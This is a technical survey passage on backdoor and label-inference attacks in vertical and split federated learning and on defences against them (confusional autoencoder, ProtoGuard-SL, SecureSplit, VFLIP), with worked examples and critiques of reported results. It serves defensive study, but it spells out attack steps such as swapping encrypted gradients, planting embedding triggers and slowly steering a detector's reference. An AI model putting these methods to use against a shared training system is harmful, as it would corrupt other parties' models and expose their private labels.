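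Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, prevents this. The parties encrypt their scores, and the active party returns encrypted gradients. Each passive party uses these to calculate an encrypted gradient for its own weights, averaged over a batch of examples, and adds a random mask. A trusted third party decrypts the result. The passive party then removes the mask and sees, unencrypted, only how the batch as a whole should change its weights. Liu and colleagues call this setting "black-boxed" because the messages about single examples are encrypted.

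Averaging doesn't hide the labels if the batch is small. Suppose that the attacker's last layer takes an embedding of $M$ numbers and that the batch holds $B$ examples. For each class $c$, the attacker sees the average gradient

$$q_c = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} u_{c,i}\, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the embedding of example $i$, which the attacker calculated itself, and $u_{c,i}$ is the hidden gradient entry whose sign gives the label. This amounts to $M$ equations with $B$ unknowns. If $B$ is no larger than $M$ and no embedding in the batch is a combination of the others, the equations have exactly one solution, and the attacker recovers every label.

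If a batch has two examples with the embeddings (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the attacker sees the average gradient (0.25, −0.25) for the class "cat", it has to solve $u_1 + 3u_2 = 0.5$ and $2u_1 + u_2 = -0.5$. The solution is $u_1 = -0.4$ and $u_2 = 0.3$, so the first example is a cat and the second isn't. With a third example in the batch, the two equations would have three unknowns and many possible solutions.

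Gradients from larger batches still contain information about the labels. Each example's gradient has exactly one negative entry, its entries add up to zero, and the attacker needs only the signs. Liu and colleagues used this in an attack called gradient inversion. The attacker guesses the label and the other party's scores for every example, calculates the gradient those guesses would produce, and adjusts the guesses until that gradient matches the real one. With two parties that each held half of every image, the attack recovered 97.7% of CIFAR-10 labels from batches of 128 and 89.3% from batches of 2,048. On CIFAR-100, it recovered 99.9% and 92.2%. Older attacks that started from 12 labelled examples per class recovered at most 74.8% of the labels on CIFAR-10 and 33.5% on CIFAR-100.

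### Swapping gradient messages

An attacker that has inferred an example's label can change the encrypted gradient to match another class. It adds an encrypted 1 to the entry for the true class and subtracts an encrypted 1 from the entry for the target class, which it can do without knowing the probabilities. In the earlier example with the classes cat, dog and horse, this changes a cat's gradient from (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), the same result as flipping its label to "dog".

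Liu and colleagues also found a gradient-replacement attack that skips the inference but needs at least one example that the attacker knows to be in the target class.

1. The attacker marks some of its examples with a trigger, such as a few coloured pixels.
2. It pairs each marked example with a known example of the target class and, in its messages to the active party, substitutes one example's scores for the other's.
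3. When the gradients come back, it updates its own layers on the marked example with the gradient meant for the target-class example, multiplied by an amplification factor $\gamma$.

The attacker's layers learn to give the target class a high score whenever the trigger appears, even though all the active party's labels are still correct. The attacker can also send random numbers for the marked examples, which keeps the active party from learning to link those examples' scores with their true labels.

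In the experiments, the attacker knew ten examples of the target class and marked about 1% of the training images. Liu and colleagues report attack success rates above 90% in some settings with little loss of overall accuracy, though a very large $\gamma$ ruined the model. The CIFAR rates were measured on 20 marked test images, so each image counts for 5 percentage points.

Encrypting the messages also hinders the defender. Under this protocol, the active party receives only encrypted scores, so it can't measure how far one example's scores are from those of other examples. A consistency check would have to run on encrypted numbers, or the parties would have to give up the encryption.

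### Disguising the labels

Liu and colleagues' own defence leaves the attacker's messages alone and makes the gradients less informative. The active party trains a small network called a confusional autoencoder, which has two halves. The encoder turns each true label $y$ into a fake label $\tilde y$ that spreads its probability over several classes, and the decoder turns the fake label back into an estimate $\hat y$ of the true one. The active party trains both on random labels, so it needs no data, and minimises

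$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y, \hat y) - \lambda_1\, \mathrm{CE}(y, \tilde y) - \lambda_2\, \mathrm{Entropy}(\tilde y)$$

CE is the cross-entropy. The first term rewards accurate decoding, the second rewards fake labels that differ from the true ones, and the third rewards fake labels that are spread widely. The active party then trains the shared model to predict the fake labels and, when the model is in use, decodes its predictions.

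If the encoder only exchanged "cat" and "dog", an attacker that identified one cat would know what the label meant for all the others. The encoder might instead turn "cat" into 45% cat and 55% dog, and "dog" into the reverse. The decoder can still tell them apart, but an attacker that inverts the gradients gets several different labels for examples of the same class. Spreading each label across classes is also essential for defending against gradient replacement. Liu and colleagues found that the backdoor still worked with $\lambda_2 = 0$, where the autoencoder only exchanges classes.

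The defence is much weaker if the attacker has labelled data. In a model completion attack, the attacker adds a final layer to its own layers and trains it on a few labelled examples. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 labels that three attacks recovered, with $\lambda_2 = 1$. For the last column, the active party also used discrete SGD, which rounds the gradients to a few levels before they are sent.

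| Attack | No defence | Autoencoder | Autoencoder and discrete SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient inversion, batches of 2,048 | 89.3% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Passive model completion, 40 labelled examples | 69.8% | 64.2% | 28.0% |
| Active model completion, 40 labelled examples | 74.1% | 72.1% | 55.0% |

The autoencoder alone lowered the model's accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and the combination by 7 to 13 points. Liu and colleagues concede that they did not design the autoencoder to defend against attackers with labelled data, who can learn how the disguised predictions correspond to the true labels. They also write that a higher $\lambda_2$ makes gradient inversion more successful, but in their table the attack recovers the fewest labels at the highest value.

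### Backdoors with true labels

Later attacks put the trigger into the embeddings. Because the attacker can't attach a false label to a triggered example, it adds the trigger to examples that belong to its target class. The server's layers learn to associate the trigger with that class, and the attacker can add the trigger to the embedding of any other input once the model is in use. The label disguise should do little to stop this. If the trigger always accompanies the fake label for "cat", the model will learn that association, and the decoder will turn its prediction back into "cat".

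*VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack now used to test most defences. The attacker needs one known example of the target class and finds others from the size of the gradients. It first sends an example's own embedding and notes the gradient. When the same example comes up again, it sends the embedding of the known example instead. If both belong to the same class, the loss stays low and the gradient small. If the known example is a cat, the gradient might grow from 0.02 to 0.03 for another cat, but to 0.40 for a dog.

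The attacker then adds a repeating pattern, $\beta \cdot (\delta, \delta, -\delta, -\delta, \ldots)$, to the coordinates in which its embeddings vary most, where $\delta$ is the average standard deviation of those coordinates and $\beta$ sets the strength. With Bai and colleagues' default of $\beta = 0.4$, each coordinate moves by less than half its normal variation, so a triggered embedding looks ordinary when each coordinate is checked separately. During training, the attacker also varies the strength at random and drops parts of the pattern, so the backdoor depends less on an exact match.

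With two parties and 1% of the examples poisoned, the VILLAIN attack had an average success rate above 90% on six datasets, and 98.7% on CIFAR-10. With more parties, each controls less of the server's input. The rate on CIFAR-10 was still 98.6% with four parties but fell to 65.6% with eight and 23.6% with sixteen.

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could obtain even one labelled example. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, argue that the attacker doesn't need one, because the gradients for its embeddings show which examples belong together. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless list this attack among those that require some knowledge of the target class, and found that gradients are informative only early in training. They conclude that no published attack is feasible if the passive parties know nothing about the task,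 and note that the active party need not tell them about it. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Trigger Essential?*, disagree because partners typically share a few training examples before they begin. A wearables company that works with an insurer could probably also guess what the model predicts. A defender can make these attacks harder by keeping sample labels and class names private, but shouldn't rely on that alone.

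When clients send their own labels, consistency checks look for a conflict between an embedding and a false label. In a VILLAIN attack, the label is true and most of the embedding describes a cat, so the check has to find the change that the trigger makes, which may give the embedding an unusual resemblance to another class. *VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the BadVFL attack in which this change is larger. The attacker replaces its data for a target-class example with data from another class before adding the trigger. If an image is divided among four parties, the server then receives three embeddings of parts of a cat and one of part of a dog, all under the true label "cat".

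Zhao and colleagues note that the model needs every party's embedding to make a prediction, so removing even a known attacker usually means rebuilding the whole system. Defences for vertical federated learning therefore try to discard or repair individual embeddings.

### Comparing an embedding with every class

Shui, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGuard-SL*, apply the consistency check to embeddings that carry true labels. The server first combines the parties' embeddings for each example into one vector. It then takes the coordinate-wise median of all vectors in a class as the prototype $p_c$ of that class, and describes every example by its similarity to all the prototypes:

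$$v_k = \big[\cos(E_k, p_1),\ \cos(E_k, p_2),\ \ldots,\ \cos(E_k, p_C)\big]$$

$E_k$ is the combined embedding of example $k$, and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The normal pattern $\mu_c$ for class $c$ is the median of the lists $v_k$ within that class. An example's score is the distance between its list and the pattern for its own label, $s_k = \lVert v_k - \mu_{y_k} \rVert$.

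Suppose the prototypes are (4, 1) for cats and (1, 4) for dogs, and the normal pattern for cats is (1.00, 0.47). An ordinary cat at (4.2, 0.8) has similarities of 1.00 to the cat prototype and 0.42 to the dog prototype, which gives a score of 0.05. If a trigger moves a cat's embedding to (3.0, 2.4), the similarities are 0.91 and 0.80, and the score is 0.34. The embedding is still closer to the cat prototype, so a nearest-class test would accept it, but its similarity to the dog prototype is much higher than is normal for a cat. Because cosine similarity ignores length, an embedding at (40, 10) has exactly the same similarities as the cat prototype, and this check can't detect an attacker that only enlarges its vectors.

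The server then ranks the scores within each class. For an example in class $c$, it calculates

$$p_k = \frac{\text{number of examples in class } c \text{ with a score of at least } s_k \;+\; 1}{\text{number of examples in class } c \;+\; 1}$$

and keeps the example only if $p_k$ exceeds a limit $\alpha$. In a class of 99 examples, the most unusual one gets 0.02 and the most typical one gets 1. At the default of $\alpha = 0.5$, the server keeps 50 of the 99 and discards 49. It would discard the same number if nobody were attacking, because the rule depends only on rank. The limit $\alpha$ is therefore roughly the share of every class that the server throws away.

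Shui and colleagues tested the defence with four clients, one of them malicious, and a poison rate of 5%. Poisoning began in round 20 of 80. Their datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Bank Marketing, a set of customer records with two classes. The table gives attack success rates for VILLAIN.

| Dataset | No defence | VFLIP | ProtoGuard-SL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 35% | 6% |
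| SVHN | 95% | 29% | 5% |
| Bank Marketing | 95% | 39% | 8% |

Two other backdoor attacks had similar results, with success rates of 3% to 7% under ProtoGuard-SL. VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 41% when Shui and colleagues removed the similarity lists, and was 36% when they kept the lists but removed the relation to all the classes. This supports comparing an embedding with other classes as well as its own.

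The choice of $\alpha$ mattered a great deal:

| $\alpha$ | VILLAIN success on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 68% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 57% |

The sudden drop between 0.3 and 0.5 probably occurs because the attack poisoned about half of the target class. If the 5% poison rate is a share of all training examples, and VILLAIN poisons only one of ten equally large classes, then 50 of every 100 examples in that class carry the trigger. A server that discards 30 of the 100 leaves at least 20 poisoned examples, and it must discard at least 50 to remove them all. If so, a defender has to set $\alpha$ at least as high as the largest poisoned share of any class, without knowing that share.

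### Filtering without labels

*SecureSplit* also removes suspicious examples during training, but does not use the labels. Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026) observe that a subtle trigger changes an embedding too little for ordinary distances to reveal it, so the server transforms the embeddings before filtering them.

1. It compresses the combined embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
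2. It expands the result to the original number of dimensions with a polynomial kernel, which adds products of the coordinates and so exaggerates small differences.
3. It takes the coordinate-wise median of all the transformed embeddings as the centre.
4. It finds the smallest radius $R$ around the centre that contains at least half of them.
5. It enlarges the radius and discards everything outside it.

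The enlarged radius is

$$R_{\mathrm{adp}} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha + \sigma}\right) R$$

where $\sigma$ is the variance of the transformed embeddings and $\alpha$ is a constant, unrelated to the $\alpha$ in ProtoGuard-SL. With the default of $\alpha = 1.5$, a variance of 0.5 enlarges the radius by 50% and a variance of 2.5 enlarges it by 25%. Dou and colleagues reason that poisoning increases the variance, so the server should be stricter when the variance is high.

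In the main tests, each of four clients held a different part of every example's features. One client was malicious and poisoned 1% of the embeddings from round 80 of 120. SecureSplit lowered VILLAIN's success rate from 76% to 6% on CIFAR-10, from 92% to 2% on MNIST, from 73% to 4% on CINIC-10 (a larger relative of CIFAR-10) and from 77% to 6% on ImageNette (larger photographs in ten classes). With three malicious clients out of eight, the rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 97% to 4%. Dou and colleagues also adapted the method to U-shaped split learning, where it did better than SafeSplit.

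Most of the benefit comes from the transformation. When Dou and colleagues applied the same filter to the original embeddings, VILLAIN still succeeded 67% of the time on CIFAR-10. A simple example shows why this is unsurprising. If half the embeddings lie around (4, 1) and half around (1, 4), the median is near (2.5, 2.5), about 2.1 from either group. A triggered embedding at (2.8, 2.2) would lie only 0.4 from the centre, so the server would accept it ahead of nearly all the honest ones. It is less clear why a single centre works after the transformation. UMAP usually places different classes in separate groups, so the filter could discard an honest class that lies far from the others.

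SecureSplit's results at high poison rates are also hard to explain. Dou and colleagues report attack success rates below 10% even when the attacker poisons 10% of all embeddings. On CIFAR-10, VILLAIN could poison that many only by poisoning every example of its target class. If the server discarded all of those embeddings, the model would have no examples of the class to learn from, and if it kept them, the backdoor should work.

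Shui and colleagues and Dou and colleagues both report surprisingly high accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under the VILLAIN attack with no defence, their models reached 80% and 84% respectively, although the clients used plain four-layer fully connected networks. Bai and colleagues reached 69% with four parties under attack, and Cho and colleagues reached 77%, both with much deeper networks designed for images. Plain networks normally do worse on photographs, so the higher results need independent confirmation. The main comparisons also leave out accuracy without an attack, so readers can't calculate the poisoning impact from them. ProtoGuard-SL's published comparison doesn't include SecureSplit, although Zhihao Dou helped design both defences.

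### Checking the parties against one another

VFLIP (2024) works when the model is in use, at which point the server has no label to compare with an embedding. It instead compares several parties' embeddings of the same person or item, which should agree. If three parties' data describe a risky insurance applicant and the fourth party's embedding suits a safe one, the fourth has probably altered it.

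To test for agreement, the server trains a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in missing parts of its input. The training data are the embeddings from the last pass through the training set. In some steps the network reconstructs one party's embedding from all the others, and in other steps from just one other party's. The server then uses each party $j$ to predict the embedding $h_i$ of each other party $i$, and measures the error:

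$$s_{j \to i} = \lVert \hat h_{j \to i} - h_i \rVert$$

If the error exceeds a threshold, party $j$ counts as a vote against $h_i$. The threshold is the mean error for party $i$ on the training data plus, in most of the tests, two standard deviations. The server removes an embedding when the votes against it exceed half the number of parties. The autoencoder then reconstructs all the embeddings from the remaining ones, and the server classifies the reconstruction. This step also weakens triggers too small for the vote to detect.

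VFLIP can still work if its autoencoder trains on poisoned embeddings. During training, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples of the target class, so the autoencoder never sees it alongside other parties' embeddings of a different class, which is the combination that occurs when the attacker uses the backdoor. An attacker could prepare for this by adding the trigger to other classes in the last training pass. Cho and colleagues found that this made VFLIP only slightly less effective but greatly weakened the backdoor.

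The voting rule makes VFLIP unsuitable for two parties. Only one party can vote against an embedding, and the rule requires more than one vote, so the server would never remove anything. With four parties, all three others have to vote against an embedding. With eight parties, of whom three are malicious, the five honest ones can reach the required five votes only if they all agree.

Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP on five datasets, repeating each experiment five times. It lowered the attack success rate from 84.4% to 7.57% on average. Depending on the dataset, accuracy fell by an average of about 1.5 to 3 percentage points with four parties and 2.5 to 4 with eight. VFLIP performed worse when the designers of later defences tested it. The table compares three tests of VILLAIN on CIFAR-10, each with one malicious party among four.

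| Test by | Success, no defence | Success with VFLIP | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy with VFLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 87% | 3% | 77% | 75% |
| Dou and colleagues | 76% | 17% | 84% | 76% |
| Shui and colleagues | 92% | 35% | 80% | 65% |

The tests used different networks and amounts of poisoning, which may explain part of the gap. The designers of a new defence also have less reason to tune an older one carefully. The published figures therefore aren't enough to determine how well VFLIP works outside the conditions Cho and colleagues chose.

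### Different limits on the attacker

None of these defences needs a clean dataset. Each relies instead on a limit to what the attacker knows or does.

| Defence | When it acts | How it uses labels | Malicious parties in the tests | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusional autoencoder | Training | Disguises them | 1 of 2, and 3 of 4 | The attacker has few or no labelled examples |
| ProtoGuard-SL | Training | Groups embeddings by class | 1 of 4 | Less than half of each class is poisoned |
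| SecureSplit | Training | Not at all | 1 of 4, and 3 of 8 | Most of all the embeddings are clean |
| VFLIP | In use | Not at all | 1 of 4, and 3 of 8 | Less than half of the parties are malicious |

ProtoGuard-SL and SecureSplit need more than an honest majority of parties. Every party contributes to every example, and both defences combine the contributions before checking them, so one malicious party could poison any number of examples. Dou and colleagues argue that it would poison only a few, because a larger number would be easier to detect. But a few examples can make up most of a rare class. If 200 of 10,000 insurance records involve fraud, poisoning 101 of the fraud records alters about 1% of the data but more than half of the class. This would violate ProtoGuard-SL's assumption but not SecureSplit's, and the median that ProtoGuard-SL uses as the prototype for fraud could come from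 the attacker's embeddings.

An attacker can also avoid every training-time filter by behaving honestly until the model is in use. *Is the Trigger Essential?* describes an attack in which the malicious party trains as instructed, records its embeddings, and uses a few labelled examples to work out which cluster belongs to which class. To get a chosen prediction later, it replaces its real embedding with an enlarged one typical of the target class. ProtoGuard-SL and SecureSplit would find nothing to remove, because the training data contain no poison. Liu, Lou and colleagues report success rates 2 to 50 times those of three older attacks, and the attack remained effective with 32 passive parties. They also designed a defence that acts when the model is in use, but it had limited success against the attack on complex datasets. VFLIP's comparison between parties is better suited to detecting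 the substitution than a training-time filter, since the false embedding should disagree with the honest ones.

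## Choosing the reference and the threshold

A sound consistency check can still fail if the operator sets it up badly. The operator has to choose what the server compares embeddings with, which layers produce them, and how large a deviation to tolerate. These choices also affect how much the clients reveal about their data.

### Sources for the reference

The server can take its reference distribution from a small trusted dataset, from the embeddings that most clients send, or from a running average of samples it accepted in earlier rounds. Attackers can influence all of these except the trusted dataset. FedEDAuth relies on a trusted dataset, and FLTrust uses one to judge model updates.

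A small dataset gives an imprecise reference. Suppose embeddings have 50 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class. The mean of 25 trusted examples is then off by about 0.2 in each coordinate and about √(50/25) = 1.4 overall. With 400 examples, the overall error falls to about 0.35.

Mistakes in the trusted labels do the most harm in the class under attack. In *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) study a server that scores clients' models on trusted data. They reason that errors in other classes affect honest and malicious clients about equally, so honest clients still rank higher, but that errors in the attacked class can put malicious clients ahead. An operator with little time to verify labels should therefore start with the classes an attacker would most like to confuse.

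Comparing clients with one another needs no trusted data, and the reference adjusts as the clients' layers change. But the median reflects the attackers' values in any class where attackers outnumber honest clients. A warning sign is a class in which the clients form two separate groups, because the larger group then sets the median, whether or not its clients are honest.

### How a running average drifts

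A running average includes earlier rounds, so one bad round can't replace the reference, but a patient attacker can still move it. In TOFD, the reference mean moves a fraction β = 0.2 of the way towards the mean of each round's accepted samples. If the accepted samples labelled A always average 0.5 from the current reference in the direction of class B, the reference moves 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per round. After 40 rounds it has moved 4 units, the whole distance from A to B in the earlier two-class example. The server would see the same modest offset of 0.5 in every round.

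*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) derives the same kind of steady movement for a detector whose centre moves 1/*n* of the way towards every point it accepts. If the attacker places each point at the edge of the accepted region, the centre moves *i*/*n* times the region's radius after *i* points. When *n* is 100, the attacker needs 400 points to move the centre four radii. The attack is ineffective if the detector keeps every point, because each new point then counts for less. Starting from 100 honest points, the attacker would need about 5,400 to move it as far. A server whose clients keep training their first layers can't use this remedy, since embeddings from early rounds no longer describe the class.

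Honest samples also resist the drift. If honest A embeddings stay at 0 and attackers supply a share $a$ of the accepted samples, always $d$ beyond the reference, the reference stops moving at

$$r = \frac{a\,d}{1-a}$$

With $d = 2$, attackers who supply 20% of the samples can move the reference by only 0.5, but those who supply 60% can move it by 3. The attackers' share of accepted samples can also grow during the attack, because the server may begin to reject honest samples as the reference moves away from them. Once the server accepts only malicious samples, there are no honest ones to limit how far the reference moves.

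Lowering β slows the drift but makes the reference lag behind honest changes. If ordinary training moves a class by 0.1 per round, its samples settle 0.5 ahead of the reference at β = 0.2 and 5 ahead at β = 0.02. At 5, the server would probably reject them. An honest class that moves by 0.1 per round produces the same offset as the attack. Xie and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at β = 0.2 and changed little at nearby values, but the attack they tested wasn't designed to steer the reference.

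A fixed set of trusted examples, or anchor, can help distinguish a class that has moved through training from a reference that attackers have moved. In each round, the trusted examples are run through the clients' current layers. Their embeddings move with the class during training, so a gap opens between the reference and the anchor if attackers move only the reference. A server that keeps the reference within 1 unit of the anchor stops the drift in the example after 10 rounds. It can't set this limit below the anchor's error, which was 1.4 for 25 examples with 50 coordinates. A gap that grows steadily in one class is a reason to investigate even before it reaches the limit.

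In split federated learning, the main server doesn't hold the clients' layers, so it is simplest for a trusted client to hold the trusted examples and send their embeddings. These embeddings fail as a reference if poisoning has altered the shared layers, because the altered layers would shift them too. The operator should therefore also track how many trusted examples the whole model classifies correctly.

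### Which embeddings to compare

Early in training, embeddings of different classes overlap, and a strict check would discard honest samples almost at random. To avoid this, the server uses a warm-up period in which it records scores but discards nothing until most trusted examples of a class lie nearest to their own class mean. Attackers can poison the model in the meantime. Tolpegin and colleagues found that a model can recover from early poisoning in federated averaging, so a short warm-up may do little lasting harm, but the server shouldn't build its reference from data that clients send during that time.

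The position of the cut layer also matters. In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each layer's output reveals about the labels. The highest estimate in the active party's layers was 13 to 307 times the highest in the passive parties' layers, and the gap widened as more parties joined. Their proof that this information increases with depth is doubtful for true labels, since a layer can't add information that its input lacked. The estimates are better read as a sign of how easily the label can be extracted. Liu, Xu and colleagues recommend moving the cut earlier to stop passive parties from inferring labels, and report that moving it by three layers made those attacks no better than guessing. An earlier cut probably also weakens the active party's consistency check.

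Even a fully trained network can be a poor source of embeddings if it learned from the labels being checked. Dey and Islam (2026) measured this in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, using a centrally trained network on CIFAR-10. They used FLIP, an attack that installs a backdoor by changing only labels, here 1,500 of 50,000. Their simplest check counts how many of each embedding's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label. They ran this check on the same labels and changed only the source of the embeddings.

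For dogs relabelled mainly as cats, the check had an AUROC of 0.546 on embeddings from the poisoned network. AUROC is the probability that a check rates a random false label as more suspicious than a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing. On embeddings from DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without labels, the AUROC was 0.967. On embeddings from a network of the same design as the poisoned one, but trained on clean labels, it was 0.995. A defender can't use that network, but the result shows that the poisoned labels had spoiled the embeddings. The poisoned network had learned to place the relabelled dogs among the cats.

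The statistic matters more in Dey and Islam's results after retraining than their conclusion suggests. They conclude that the space matters more than the statistic. The table compares three checks on frozen DINOv2 embeddings, each of which deleted 2,728 images before the network was retrained. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 94.7% of the time.

| Check | AUROC | Attack success after retraining |
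|---|---|---|
| Labels of the nearest neighbours | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Distance from class means, after dropping outliers | 0.951 | 25.7% |
| Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors | 0.959 | 67.3% |

The check with the lowest AUROC gave the safest model. AUROC covers the whole ranking, but the defender deletes only the most suspicious end. An operator comparing checks should therefore retrain the model and measure the attack success rate. The embeddings determine whether a check can work. Among checks that work, the choice of statistic made a difference of more than 40 percentage points.

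The benefit of a frozen encoder also depends on whether the check uses labels. Activation clustering looks for a separate group inside each class without using the labels. Its AUROC fell from 0.903 on the poisoned network's embeddings to 0.122 on DINOv2's. The graph in HealSplit doesn't use labels either, so a frozen encoder might not help it.

Before training, an operator with correctly labelled examples can check which classes an encoder separates. Dey and Islam counted how many images of one class could be given another class's label and still match the labels of at least half their neighbours. The count was 0 for trucks relabelled as deer and 265 for dogs relabelled as cats. Deleting suspicious images cut the attack's success rate to 0.2% for the first pair, but only to about 24% for the second. Two other pairs, with counts of 72 and 82, also ended near 24%. The attack was almost eliminated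 for the pair with a count of 0, but among the other three pairs, a higher count didn't mean that more of the attack survived.

This study was not federated, and the defender had all the images. In federated learning, the clients would have to run the encoder, so a malicious client could submit embeddings of other images, as with FedEDAuth. This is harder in split federated learning if the frozen encoder replaces the clients' layers. Freezing those layers also stops false labels from gradually moving a client's embeddings towards the wrong class. On one graphics processor, encoding all 50,000 images took 278 seconds, about 8% of the time needed to train the network, but phones would take much longer.

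The encoder must also suit the data. A nearest-neighbour classifier using DINOv2 embeddings correctly labels 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images without further training. Dey and Islam didn't test medical scans or industrial images, where DINOv2 embeddings may separate classes poorly.

### How many honest clients the threshold flags

A low error rate can still produce many false alarms, because the server runs many tests. With 80 honest clients, 10 classes and a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a client in a class, the server should expect

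$$80 \times 10 \times 0.01 = 8$$

false flags per round. If the server excluded every client at its first flag, and errors were independent, only 37% of honest clients would remain after 10 rounds and fewer than 1% after 50. In practice, clients train on the same examples again and again, so the same unlucky clients would get most of the flags.

One false flag every 10 rounds would require an error rate of 1 in 8,000. A threshold that strict lets more attacks through. For single samples in the two-class example, the threshold would be a squared distance of 18, so the false pair at 14.48 would pass. Tests on a client's average can use a stricter error rate because averages vary less than single samples.

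TOFD flags clients whose Wasserstein distance is more than three standard deviations above the median. If the distances followed a normal distribution, this rule would wrongly flag about one client per round in this example. Wasserstein distances can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, so the real number is likely to be higher, especially with non-IID data. TOFD's readmission test then clears some of the flagged clients.

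Some defences discard a fixed share of clients or samples instead of using a threshold. Honest Score discards clients, and SPECTRE, an older backdoor defence, discards samples. A fixed share makes the loss of data predictable, but the server loses that data even when nobody is attacking. When Dey and Islam set SPECTRE to delete 20% of every class, it reduced the truck attack's success to 1% but deleted 10,000 images, whereas their check on class means needed to delete only 2,981.

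The server should apply whichever rule it uses to each class separately, because scores that are normal in a varied class may be suspicious in a uniform one. SPECTRE found 23% of the false labels when Dey and Islam had it delete the 2,728 highest-scoring images overall, and 80% when it deleted the same number from the class that held nearly all the false labels. In TOFD, replacing the class-specific sample thresholds with an average threshold lowered accuracy on MNIST from 85.8% to 83.7% with evenly mixed data and from 81.8% to 78.5% with non-IID data.

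### Honest clients that look malicious

Random errors spread across clients and classes, so flags spread the same way suggest that the threshold is too strict. Repeated flags on the same client need a closer look, because that client may be an attacker or may be honest but have unusual data.

A different scanner may shift a hospital's embeddings by a similar amount in every class. The server could subtract the hospital's average shift before testing each class. If an attacker moved one of ten class means by 4 units, this correction would remove only 0.4, and the remaining 3.6 would still stand out. A hospital that treats a rare form of a disease is harder to distinguish from an attacker, because its shift affects one class, as a targeted attack would.

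Different labelling conventions are even harder to handle. If one clinic calls borderline tumours malignant and the others call them benign, its embeddings and labels look exactly like those of a malicious client that relabels benign tumours as malignant, so no threshold can separate the two. The operator has to ask the clinic how it assigns labels, preferably before training starts.

Honest Score addresses another difference between honest clients, the mix of classes they hold. It tests models instead of embeddings, using a clean dataset with equal numbers of examples from every class. Li and colleagues set the dataset's size at 5% of the training data. In each round, the server takes four steps.

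1. It measures the accuracy of every client's model on each class.
2. It measures the global model's accuracy on each class and subtracts it from 1 to get the class's risk.
3. It multiplies each client's accuracies by the risks and adds up the results.
4. It averages the updates of the clients with the highest scores and ignores the rest.

In Li and colleagues' example, three classes have risks of 0.76, 0.45 and 0.43. A client with accuracies of 0.71, 0.82 and 0.65 scores 1.19, and one with 0.41, 0.80 and 0.97 scores 1.09. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second does badly on the class that the global model recognises least well, so the server trusts it less.

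In a test on MNIST with 20 clients, five clients relabelled 5s as 8s. When the data was evenly mixed, models trained with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or FLTrust correctly classified between 53% and 60% of 5s, about the same as plain averaging without an attack. When each client's data came mostly from a few classes, all four correctly classified 2% or fewer. The models trained with Krum, the median and the trimmed mean also classified no 9s correctly, although that class wasn't attacked, probably because these defences had discarded the updates of honest clients that held most of the 9s. The model trained with Honest Score correctly classified 66% of 5s and 88% of 9s.

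Li and colleagues varied only how much of each class a client held, so this success doesn't carry over directly to the hospitals with different scanners or labelling conventions. Honest Score can also penalise an honest client that lacks a class. In the three-class example, a client with accuracies of 0.10, 0.95 and 0.95 would score 0.91, lower than the suspected attacker. The server also needs to know roughly how many clients are malicious to decide how many to keep.

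A consistency check could apply the idea of risk by using a stricter threshold only for classes that the global model has begun to misclassify. With a false-positive rate of 1% in one such class and 0.1% in each of the other nine, the 80 honest clients would get about 1.5 false flags per round instead of 8. But the check would become stricter only after the attack had begun to work.

### What the clients give away

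A consistency check needs both embeddings and labels, and both can reveal private data. A label may itself be a diagnosis, and a server can often turn embeddings back into images. In *Guarding the Middle*, Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan (2026) consider a server that follows the protocol but tries to recover the clients' data. The server runs images similar to the clients' own through a client's layers and trains another network to reconstruct each image from its embedding. It then applies that network to the embeddings that clients send.

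If the main server keeps a trusted dataset and a copy of the clients' layers to update its anchor, it has everything it needs to carry out this attack, which is a good reason to leave the anchor with a trusted client. A public frozen encoder removes this safeguard, since everyone has its weights.

Zaland and colleagues protect the data by having each client add random noise to its images and by averaging the embeddings of at least three clients before they reach the server's layers. The table shows how closely reconstructions matched the originals in ResNet18, a common image network, on a scale where 1 means identical.

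| Protection | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Noise | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Averaging | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The choice of cut layer had a larger effect. With both protections in place, moving the cut one block deeper lowered the similarity on CIFAR-10 from 0.55 to 0.04. A deeper cut usually also separates the classes better, so it can help both privacy and the check, but clients do more of the computation. In vertical federated learning, a deeper cut also gives passive parties a better chance of inferring the labels.

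The protections make a consistency check less sensitive. If noise raised the standard deviation of each class from 1 to 1.5 in the two-class example, the squared distance of the false pair at (3.8, 0.2) would fall from 14.48 to 6.44. The check would then miss the pair at a threshold of 9.21, which flags 1% of honest samples.

Averaging is worse for the check. Suppose the server averages one false embedding, 4 units from the class mean, with two honest ones at the mean. The result lies 1.33 units away. Even after allowing for the smaller spread of averages, the squared distance falls from 16 to 5.33, which also passes. If the average did stand out, it wouldn't show which of the three clients was responsible. And if the three embeddings had different labels, the server would have no single class to compare the average with.

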